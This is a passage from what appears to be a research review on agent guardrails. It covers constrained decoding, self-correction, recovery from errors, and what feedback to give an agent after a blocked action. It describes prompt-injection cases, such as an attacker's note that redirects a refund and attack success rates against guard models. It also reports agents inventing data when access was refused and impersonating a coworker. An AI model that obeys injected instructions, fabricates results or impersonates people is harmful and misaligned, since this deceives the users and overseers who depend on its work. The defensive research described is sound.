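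Masking alone seems unlikely to have caused this, because if a model's outputs are already valid, there is almost nothing to mask and the outputs should barely change. Perhaps the decoder enforced a stricter layout than the validator, such as a fixed order of fields, or the two conditions differed in some other way. Ray treats the result as a property of the whole serving system and recommends testing each combination of model and software. The calendar result is a good reason to run such tests, but it is weak evidence about masking in general.

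### Constraining a model's reflections

Models are often poor at correcting themselves without outside feedback. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether making a model reflect in a fixed format would help. Qwen3-8B answered questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, it was told only that the answer was wrong, wrote a reflection on the mistake and tried again. It reflected either in free text or under constrained decoding, which made it choose one of five error types and then write a rule for the next attempt.

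Accuracy was 50.0% with free reflection and 38.0% with the form. Of the 100 questions, 23 were answered correctly only with free reflection and 11 only with the form. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.059).

In 96 of the 100 first reflections, the model chose "formatting mismatch" as the error type. On 58 questions it then repeated the same formatting error until its attempts ran out. Zhou argues that satisfying the required format left the model too little capacity to find deeper mistakes.

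The evidence for that is weak. The test used one small model, and a 12-point difference on 100 questions could be chance. Zhou also selected the questions by how free reflection had done on them, taking 55 that it had solved on a later attempt and 45 that it had never solved. A second run of free reflection might also have failed on some of the 55.

The feedback also favoured the diagnosis the model kept making, because the test accepted only exact matches. When the expected answer was "three centuries", the test rejected "Three". When reflecting freely, the model noted that its answer was right and repeated it, but when filling in the form, it wrote a rule to answer "Three centuries", which passed. The study had no condition in which the model reflected freely before filling in the form, so it can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of having to fill it in immediately.

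### Constraining only the answer

Nguyen and colleagues argue that constrained decoding has been blamed for damage done by prompts and formats. Their proof holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed and constrains only the final answer. If the right answer $Y^*$ is itself valid, its probability becomes

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\geq\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

because each $Z_t$ is at most 1. Masking removes only competitors of the right answer, so it can't make that answer less likely.

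The seat example fits this result. Masking raised the probability of `1` from 0.1 to 0.25, although `4` was still more likely. The proof counts `one` as wrong because the harness can't read it, while a person would count it as right. This difference explains part of the conflict with Ray, whose 19.7% includes right answers in unreadable outputs. Counting unreadable answers as wrong also inflates some of the measured gains. On school maths problems, Gemma2-9B's score rose from 0% to 86.7% when masking enforced the JSON format, but only 0.2% of its unconstrained outputs could be parsed.

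Putting knowledge about the answer into the schema can improve accuracy further. In one task, ten models had to join the last letters of four names. They reasoned freely and then wrote the answer as JSON. Enforcing the JSON format alone added at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten. Also requiring exactly four letters added another 1.0 to 17.4 points. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a correctly but then wrote "oya", and the constraint restored the missing letter. An airline could similarly allow only the booking codes that belong to the customer.

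The proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which can exclude good lines of thought along with bad ones. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition maths by 6.6 points.

### Solving first and formatting afterwards

Most of these results can be explained by what the constraint applies to and when it starts. Constraining a short answer after the model has worked it out mostly removes format errors. A format that applies from the first token also affects the reasoning or leaves no room for it. Ray's schema allowed only an answer, and Zhou's form required a diagnosis before any explanation.

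*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared the two orders directly, using prompts instead of masking. The table shows its results beside similar comparisons from Ray and from Nguyen and colleagues, who used masking.

| Models and task | Accuracy when formatting while solving | Accuracy when solving first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard maths (Fan) | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, hard maths (Fan) | 37.4% | 56.7% |
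| Four small models, mixed tasks (Ray) | 26.8% | 40.7% |
| Llama3-8B, last letters (Nguyen and colleagues) | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, last letters (Nguyen and colleagues) | 79.6% | 76.4% |

Solving first was better in every row but the last. Part of Haiku's loss came from the long JSON answers, which often hit the output limit before they were finished.

Researchers disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it by masking lowers scores more. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking six open models for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Luv Verma found that on three models the request changed little, while masking lowered scores by between 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Developers can avoid much of either loss by letting the model answer freely and reformat its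 answer in a second call. When Lee and colleagues tried this, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2.

Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when they have to follow a format. Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or none. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 percentage points in Fan's test on competition maths, but that is only seven of 133 questions. A current agent probably loses very little when it fills in three fields of a cancellation.

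### Constraining the call and checking its meaning

The practical rule is to let the model reason freely, constrain only the final call, and check the call's meaning separately. The flight agent should first work out in ordinary text, or in hidden reasoning, which seats the customer wants to cancel. The schema should apply only once the agent starts writing the call.

The harness also shouldn't force a function call when the model may need to think or ask a question. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its maths answers through a function call, the model wrote no working beforehand and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model rarely used it and scored 57%. Schemas should also include options that let the model answer truthfully, such as "not checked" for an allergy test.

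Checking an output's meaning requires testing more than its format. Hedayati Pirouzan (2026), in *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, had GPT-4o-mini design 150 electronic circuits and tested each circuit's wiring before running it in a simulator. Of the 33 circuits that failed at least one of these tests, only three had an invalid format. In a sample of 45 circuits, asking the model to repair its errors raised the number with sound wiring from 18 to 38, but the number with the requested components rose only from 30 to 32.

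An output that runs without an error can still be wrong. In a simple circuit with one loose connection, the simulator reported 5.00 volts instead of 2.50 and gave no warning. An airline's reservation system would likewise accept a call to cancel four seats even if the customer had confirmed a different number. To catch that error, a gate has to compare the number in the call with the number the customer confirmed. Ray also recommends recording valid but wrong outputs separately, since a rising share of valid calls can otherwise hide a rising share of wrong ones.

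## When can an agent correct its own errors?

Suppose the flight agent has prepared a call to cancel four seats, although the customer asked to cancel one. It could notice the mismatch by rereading the conversation before sending the call, or it could send the call and see from the updated booking that something went wrong. When it rereads, the model has only its own judgment, whereas the updated booking gives it new evidence. Models correct themselves far more reliably when they have new evidence, which a guardrail can provide.

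### Review without new evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model answers a question, looks for problems in its answer without outside help, and then answers again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only about a point on GSM8K, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the request to review probably pushed the model to switch to one of them.

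Huang and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting gains from the same procedure had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. When the model had to judge its own answers, it could not do so reliably.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues' survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to review its own answers improves them in general tasks. Self-correction worked reliably when models received outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or were trained on large amounts of correction data. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is producing good feedback, and warned that some studies start from needlessly weak first answers, which makes any revision look good.

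### The arithmetic of a second look

A second look can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

where $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $r$ is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $h$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. Review helps only if $r/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A model that is right half the time gains whenever $r$ exceeds $h$. A model that is right 95% of the time gains only if it fixes wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

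Two of the 29 open models that Zhang tested illustrate this. Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, on GSM8K, each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The larger model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 19.1% for the smaller model. Yet the larger model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points while the smaller model's rose by 25.5, because 89% of the larger model's first answers were already right, compared with 17% of the smaller model's. A score of 17% is very poor for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, so its gain may partly reflect the weak first attempts that Kamoi and colleagues had warned about.

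With code too, a model raises its score by reviewing its own work only if it fixes more solutions than it breaks. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models reviewed their own solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 solutions and broke 6, which raised its score from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed three and broke three, so its score stayed at 91.4%.

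### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working, often including checks, before they answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined what eight such models did after they first reached an answer to a maths problem. More than 90% of the later reflections only confirmed that answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections made up 17% to 48% of the text the models generated and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

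Asking newer models for a separate review does little harm but does not help much either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% on a reasoning test and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These losses are much smaller than those reported in 2023.

Unaided review works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, which are harder to check, Haiku's score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The flight agent can easily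 check whether the number of seats in a call matches the number in the customer's message, but it can't easily check whether an ambiguous message means one seat or four.

Models also overlook mistakes in their own text that they could correct elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and reports an average rate of 64.5%, with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed only the label on a wrong claim, so that it seemed to come from a user or a memory store instead of the model's own reasoning. Models then flagged the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In many cases, the models could evidently recognize the mistake but did not do so when it appeared as their own reasoning.

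### SWE-agent's editor

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of a guardrail that helps an agent recover from its errors. The coding agent had its own file editor, which was connected to a linter. When an edit introduced a serious syntax error, such as wrong indentation, the editor discarded the edit, showed the agent the error and the code before and after the change, and prompted it to try again.

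Yang and colleagues tested a check that responds to an edit containing a syntax error by restoring the file and showing the agent an error message. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0% of 300 real software issues with the check and 15.0% without it. They explain the gain by noting that agents often introduce a syntax error and then edit the same lines repeatedly. The difference is only nine issues, so chance could account for much of it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the error message or the restored file helped more. Both probably matter, since the agent can use the message to correct its edit while the file stays in a state that runs.

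Even with the check, an edit was less likely to succeed once an attempt had been rejected. In a larger set of 2,294 issues, 51.7% of runs included at least one rejected edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one rejection. A rejected edit is therefore a useful warning sign, although this does not prove that the rejection makes the agent worse, because difficult edits are more likely to fail on both the first and second tries.

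### One message from outside

Agents have improved a lot since then, but they still find it hard to tell whether their own work is right. *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 programming requests. Each agent started each new request from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents never saw the results. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains.

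The same models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The agents' own tests did not help much. In a sample of 600 submissions from five models, the agent's last test run had passed in 78% of the faulty submissions and 73% of the correct ones.

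One reason is that a model often makes the same mistake in its code and its test, as Codex CLI did with Dhuri's idempotency rule. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed runs on engineering calculations. In 28.5% of them, the agent's code and its check shared an unvalidated assumption or error.

Cuadron and Gupta then told agents running on five models, four of them from the group of ten, that outside verification had failed. The message did not say what was wrong, and each agent was allowed one round of repair. The agents repaired between 29% and 45% of their failed requests. When all ten agents received this message after every failure, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same faulty code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the information in the message.

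The repairs also raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked before. But false alarms did surprisingly little damage. When the researchers told two of the agents that correct work had failed, the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. Models in 2023 abandoned right answers much more readily, although coding agents also have the advantage of being able to run their code before changing it.

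The message in these experiments came from hidden tests that checked whether the code did what it should. Few companies have such a reliable check for every request, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary guardrail would achieve.

A separate model can provide an outside check on an agent's work only if it can see the relevant facts. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a judge model read transcripts of an agent's work. On one task, where the transcript did not show the real result, the judge accepted 40% of the changes that made things worse. On another, where the result was visible, this failure disappeared. The agent's own assessment of its progress was useless on both tasks.

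### How often agents recover during a task

An agent partway through a task is better placed to correct errors than a model rereading an answer, because it sees the result of each step. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies how often agents resolve errors without help from a person or a guardrail, which it calls self-recovery. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded runs. Two language models marked where each error began and whether the agent resolved it, and three researchers checked every label.

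In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there at the next step. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that to resume the search. No guardrail was involved, and the error delayed the agent by only a few steps.

Agents resolved 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, and 32.8% of those on web tasks. The table gives the figures by model.

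| Model | Tasks | Errors | Resolved by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 still resolved 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%, so easier tasks do not explain the gap between the two. The gap between desktop and web tasks is harder to interpret because the web runs used a different model and agent framework. The web recordings also lacked the original screenshots, which may have made some recoveries impossible to confirm. All four models are at least several months old, and current models may well recover more often.

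Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents usually noticed an error about one step after making it. A few recoveries took much longer, up to 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For example, it might stop switching between two product pages and choose the right product.

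Resolving one error seemed to help agents resolve similar ones. After an agent had resolved an error, it resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked. Another explanation is that some types of error are always easy to resolve.

Agents were also more likely to finish the task when they fixed all their errors, but not when they fixed only some. Among 727 runs with errors, agents finished the task in 60.0% of runs where they resolved every error, 18.0% where they resolved some, and 20.6% where they resolved none. Easier tasks probably explain part of this difference, since their errors are also easier to fix. Even so, the number of recoveries would be a poor indicator of whether a run is on track, so a harness would do better to record whether any error remains unresolved.

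Agents that fail to recover often have the evidence they need. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs from older multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling, and the sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded. Still, the results suggest that a guardrail can sometimes help just by pointing to a fact the agent has already seen.

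### Predicting recovery

A harness could leave an error alone if it could predict that the agent would resolve it. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to make this prediction. When an error occurs, ReCoF receives the task's goal and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. Small models trained on past errors estimate whether the agent will recover, a language model assesses the current error, and ReCoF combines their outputs.

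On 238 desktop errors from tasks it had not seen, ReCoF correctly predicted whether the agent would recover about 74% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 77% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Always predicting recovery would have been right 56%, 63% and 67% of the time, respectively. For Sonnet 4.5, asking a language model to make the prediction worked almost as well as ReCoF (76.2% compared with 76.5%). ReCoF also missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that the agents never resolved, so a harness that relied on it would leave many stuck agents without help.

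The researchers did not intervene, so their results show that recovery is partly predictable, but not that acting on the predictions would help agents finish more tasks.

### A rule for waiting or intervening

The choice between waiting and intervening depends on more than the chance of recovery. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent resolves an error alone and $q$ the chance that it gets resolved if someone intervenes. Let $L$ be the cost of leaving it unresolved and $I$ the cost of the interruption, including any delay and a person's time. Waiting then costs $(1-p)L$ on average, while intervening costs $I+(1-q)L$. Intervening is cheaper if

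$$(q-p)\,L > I$$

In words, the extra chance of fixing the error, multiplied by what the error would cost, must exceed the cost of interrupting.

ReInBench gives values for $p$ but not for $q$. If a hint resolved 80% of errors, it would be worthwhile for the web agent, which resolves 32.8% alone, as long as the interruption cost less than 47% of $L$. For Sonnet 4.5 on desktop tasks, which resolves 65.9% alone, the limit would be 14%. The same hint could therefore be worth giving to the web agent but not to Sonnet 4.5.

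Help can be worthwhile even if it often fails. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, GPT-6 Astra repaired 12.0% of newly failing tests during the next request without a message and 39.3% with one. The message was a weak intervention, but it still added 27 percentage points because the agent rarely found these mistakes alone.

The chance of recovery also falls if an error persists. On desktop tasks, about half of the recoveries took two steps or fewer. Out of 100 errors, the agent would therefore resolve roughly 27 within two steps and 28 later, and would never resolve the other 45. If an error is still there after two steps, the chance that the agent will resolve it has fallen from 55% to about 38%. With the same assumed hint, the largest acceptable loss from interrupting rises from 25% to 42% of $L$. For errors that are easy to undo, a reasonable default is to wait two or three steps and then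 help.

Waiting much longer is risky because the agent keeps building on the mistake, which increases $L$. In the programming chains, agents failed about twice as often on requests that began with broken code as on those that began with working code. Some of those requests were harder, but the agents also did worse on them than when they started the same requests from the original developers' working code.

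### Actions that cannot be undone

The rule assumes that resolving an error undoes its harm. If the flight agent emails a passport number to a stranger, the harm remains even if the agent notices at the next step. Nobody can resolve the error, so $p$ and $q$ are both zero and, under the rule, intervening is never worthwhile. That is correct once the email has gone out, but to protect the passenger, the decision whether to intervene has to come before the harness runs the call.

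At that point, a different calculation applies. Let $m$ be the chance that the proposed action is a harmful mistake and $c$ the chance that a check would catch it. The check is worthwhile if

$$m\,c\,L > I$$

where $I$ is now the average cost of checking one call, including false blocks. Suppose that a review costs $5 and catches 90% of mistakes, and that a wrongly deleted database would cost $50,000. The review pays for itself if more than about one deletion in 9,000 is a mistake. The agent's ability to recover does not appear in the formula at all, so a better record of self-recovery is no reason to remove the check.

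Scores designed for ordinary errors can hide this difference. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) scores tool-using agents by how often they succeed and how much text they generate. This is sensible for a failed database query that the agent can repeat, but a run that destroys data gets the same score as one that gives up after generating the same amount of text.

Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and messaged someone else. Resetting the agent's memory would leave the new name and the message in place. A restored agent may even repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment.

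Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the system that carries it out. Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to requests like the one that affected PocketOS, which gave people and agents time to notice a mistaken deletion and cancel it. Emails and completed payments have no such delay, so the check still has to happen before the action.

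## What should a guardrail tell the agent after it blocks an action?

An agent's response to a block depends partly on what it learns about the block. A guardrail can return a bare denial, give feedback, compute a repair or escalate the decision to a person.

### One denied refund and four responses

Suppose an online shop sends refunds only to the payment method the customer used. A customer who paid for a lamp by credit card wants the refund sent to PayPal. The agent proposes a return that refunds to PayPal, and a gate blocks the call.

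If the guardrail returns only a denial, the agent has to guess whether the reason was the order's status, the customer's login or the payment method. It might repeat the same call, or tell the customer that the shop does not accept the return.

With feedback on a blocked action, the agent learns what to change. LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, returns the names of the failed rules, the evidence it used and a hint in plain language, such as "refund to the card used for this order". The Lean proofs cover the verdict but not the wording of the hint. The agent still has to write the new call and should tell the customer where the refund will go.

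With a repair, the guardrail replaces PayPal with the credit card and the harness runs the corrected call. This is fast, but someone should ask the customer first, because they may prefer to keep the lamp.

With escalation, an employee sees the call, the rule and the conversation. Only the employee can grant an exception, but the customer has to wait.

Feedback can also bring an agent back to its task after an attack. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but the transaction list contains a note from an attacker, Eve, telling the agent to pay her instead. When the agent tries to pay Eve, a model judges whether the recipient fits Alice's request, and a fixed rule then denies the payment. The harness returns the denial in place of the tool's result, with a warning that the user never named this recipient. The agent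 then pays Bob. A bare denial would also have stopped the payment to Eve, but the agent might have abandoned the refund.

### LeanGuard with and without feedback

Sankar and colleagues compared bare denials with feedback on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted every task both ways. A blocked action counted as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action.

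| | Bare denial | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Actions recovered | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Denials followed by the same call, now allowed | 4% | 7% |

The rise in recoveries is probably real (p = 0.02), but agents with feedback still recovered fewer than 10% of denied actions. Recoveries rose from 3 to 10 for the 27-billion-parameter model, but stayed at 5 for the smallest model and fell from 9 to 8 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

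The effect on task success is less certain. The success rate rose from 68.9% with bare denials to 70.9% with feedback, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Four models improved, but the largest fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Feedback is unlikely to have caused that fall, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that the largest model solved only with bare denials, its run with feedback had no denials, so it received no feedback. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the simulated customer's replies varied, so the two runs could differ before any action was blocked.

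Some denied actions should stay denied, so a low recovery rate is not always a failure. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials from both conditions by what would have fixed them. The table adds a suitable message for each kind.

| What would fix the call | Denials | Suitable message |
|---|---|---|
| Different argument values | 252 | The values the policy allows |
| A tool that belongs to the agent | 534 | The right tool, or what to ask the customer to do |
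| An earlier step, such as a login | 298 | The missing step |
| The customer's approval | 185 | What the customer must confirm |
| Nothing, because the action is already done | 191 | Confirmation that it is done |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids it | 153 | An instruction to stop and tell the customer |

The 534 denials came mainly from telecom agents that tried to operate the customer's own phone. The right response is to ask the customer to change the setting, but this would not count as recovering the denied action. Together with the last two rows, these cases make up 54% of the denials. The recovery rate therefore understates how often agents responded sensibly, but nobody has measured by how much.

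Specific messages seem to help most when they name an action the agent is allowed to take. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment by Ray and Goyal in which feedback that listed permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. For a malformed call, one line may be enough. The guardrail that Naik and colleagues built for *GuardianAgentBench* returns messages such as "Missing required parameter user_id".

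### Computing a repair

A guardrail can compute a repair only when changing the call's arguments would be enough, which was true of 252 of the 1,613 denials (16%). For these, Sankar and colleagues built a search that looks for a permitted call close to the one the agent proposed. If $x$ stands for the proposed arguments, the search needs new arguments $x'$ that satisfy

$$\exists x' \in \mathcal{C}:\; \text{EditOK}(x, x') \;\land\; D(x') = \text{allow}$$

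Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference, $D$ is LeanGuard's decision with the database and history held fixed, and $\text{EditOK}$ is the condition that an edit must preserve what the user wanted. The search does not use a language model. It returns the first candidate for which Lean can prove both conditions.

For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the search can reduce the 70 to 40 when the task allows a smaller amount. That might suit a donation, but 40 units won't buy a 70-unit ticket. The proof guarantees that the policy allows the repaired call, but whether the call is still useful depends on how well $\text{EditOK}$ is written.

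The search found a repair for 88 of the 252 denials (35%), in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, it changed the refund for a return to the original payment method, as in the lamp example. Excluding denied returns, it found a repair for 24 of 187 denials (13%). In 18 of those 24, the repair was to pay for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate, a change the customer might well refuse.

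Sankar and colleagues ran the search only on records of finished runs, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and it solved the task in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is weak evidence that repairs would help, because an agent that can find the fix is probably better at the rest of the task too.

Live repair has been tested on text. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, took 426 replies by commercial models that had scored too low on eight qualities, including safety and transparency. They compared three ways to fix them:

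| Method | Replies that reached the threshold | Usefulness afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Separate model rewrites the reply | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The rewriting model was told to satisfy the same eight qualities that the test scored, so its high pass rate is unsurprising. Its rewrites were also less useful than the original replies, which averaged 4.70 for usefulness. A guardrail that repairs output can therefore pass its own check while making the output less useful to the user.

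Feedback had a smaller effect when Verma and colleagues tested tool calls. Agents executed unsafe calls in 7.7% of runs when a guardrail checked the calls first, and in 7.1% when the agents could also revise their plans after a block. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614).

### Where the message appears in the conversation

An agent normally sees a denial as a tool result, just as it sees any failed call. Woo and colleagues studied how to present such failures. They did not test guardrail blocks, but the agent faces the same choice of repeating the call, changing it or stopping. They distinguish four kinds of error:

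- A **transient** error, such as a dropped connection, should clear if the agent repeats the call.
- A **fixable** error names a value that the agent should change.
- An **unrecoverable** error, such as a refused permission, means that the agent should stop and tell the user.
- An **ambiguous** error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response.

The researchers wrote one sentence of guidance for each of the first three kinds. They then varied where the guidance appeared and whether the failed call and its result stayed in the conversation. In the last three forms below, a note from the harness also describes the failed call.

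| Form | Failed call and result | Place of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | No guidance |
| C1 | Kept | End of the tool result |
| C2 | Removed | End of the user's earlier message |
| C3 | Kept | New user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | New user message |

In a first study of six open models, five rarely retried a call after a transient error when the conversation was unmodified (0% to 37% of cases). Form C2 fixed this, but Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after unrecoverable errors. That model stopped in none of 60 cases even when the guidance included "Do not call any tool again", but it stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed exchange.

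The larger Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern in the second study, stopping after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the unmodified conversation, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. This may be because C2 looks like a request nobody has acted on yet, whereas C3 shows a failed attempt followed by a new instruction, but Woo and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism. Most of C3's effect seems to come from the new message, because C4, which keeps that message but removes the failed exchange, scored only 2 to 4 points below C3 across all models. C2 and C3 performed about equally well on models other than the two Llamas.

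Keeping the failed exchange may matter more in real work. In conversations from six real coding sessions, C3 led to the right next step in 57.8% of cases with a 27-billion-parameter model, against 45.6% for C2. Both put their note in a new message here, so the gap reflects the history missing from C2. With another model, the difference was small enough to be chance. C2 and C3 both did much better than the unmodified conversation, which scored 34 points below C3 with each model.

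Woo and colleagues then built C3 into the software that runs the model, and this software had to recognise errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, success on visible errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient errors. The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A program that was given the exact kind of every error did 17 to 19 points better still, even though it used the weaker C1 position. A guardrail has an advantage here because it can report its own reason for blocking the call instead of inferring one from an error message.

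On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks, C3 made no measurable difference (−1.1 and +0.5 points). The benchmark scores the final state after several turns, so one better decision may not change the result. One of the faults in the benchmark is a missing tool, which the software treated as ambiguous, so it gave no guidance.

A small test with a coding agent comes closest to a guardrail block. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With C3, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs after a single request. Without C3, it reported the problem in seven of 12 runs and wrote a results file with invented data in five.

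Following C3's advice to repeat a call could duplicate a payment that timed out, so a harness should give that advice only when repetition is safe. C3's note also copies the tool's error text into a user message, where a model may give it more authority, so an attacker who controls the error text could use it to insert instructions. A guardrail can avoid this injection risk by describing the block in its own fixed wording, as MetaPermit's rules do.

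### Feedback during an attack

How a guardrail responds matters more during an attack, because the user's request is legitimate even though the agent's proposed action is not. Ending the run stops the attack but also abandons the request. Mou and colleagues designed TS-Flow to keep the agent working on the request. When their guard model, TS-Guard, flags a tool call, TS-Flow adds the guard's analysis to the agent's input, and the agent reconsiders.

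They compared this with LlamaFirewall, a guardrail that ends the run, using TS-Guard as the judge in both. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of users' tasks that the agent completed.

| Agent and benchmark | No guardrail | End the run | TS-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2% / 26.9% | 1.0% / 20.8% | 1.2% / 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6% / 42.6% | 1.1% / 36.5% | 1.8% / 42.7% |
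| GPT-4o, ASB | 80.0% / 48.0% | 5.5% / 46.6% | 6.2% / 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB | 86.5% / 52.3% | 6.5% / 50.0% | 7.0% / 58.1% |

TS-Flow let slightly more attacks through than LlamaFirewall but completed more tasks in every row. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because LlamaFirewall also filtered the agent's input.

The content of the feedback mattered too. When Qwen2.5-14B received only TS-Guard's safety rating, 26.0% of the ASB attacks succeeded, compared with 7.0% when it received the full analysis. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to use the feedback. A harness should therefore keep a forbidden call blocked regardless of how the agent responds to the explanation.

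TRIAD, a framework by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, adds an explicit choice between refusing and revising. The guard model makes this choice, and the agent carries it out. For each planned action, a model called Tri-Guard gives one of three verdicts:

- **Proceed.** The harness runs the action.
- **Update.** The agent receives a written analysis and revises its plan, which Tri-Guard then checks again.
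- **Refuse.** The agent writes a refusal and ends the task without calling another tool.

If the shop's agent follows a planted note while handling a return, the right verdict is "update", because the customer still wants to return the item. If the customer asks for help with card fraud, the right verdict is "refuse".

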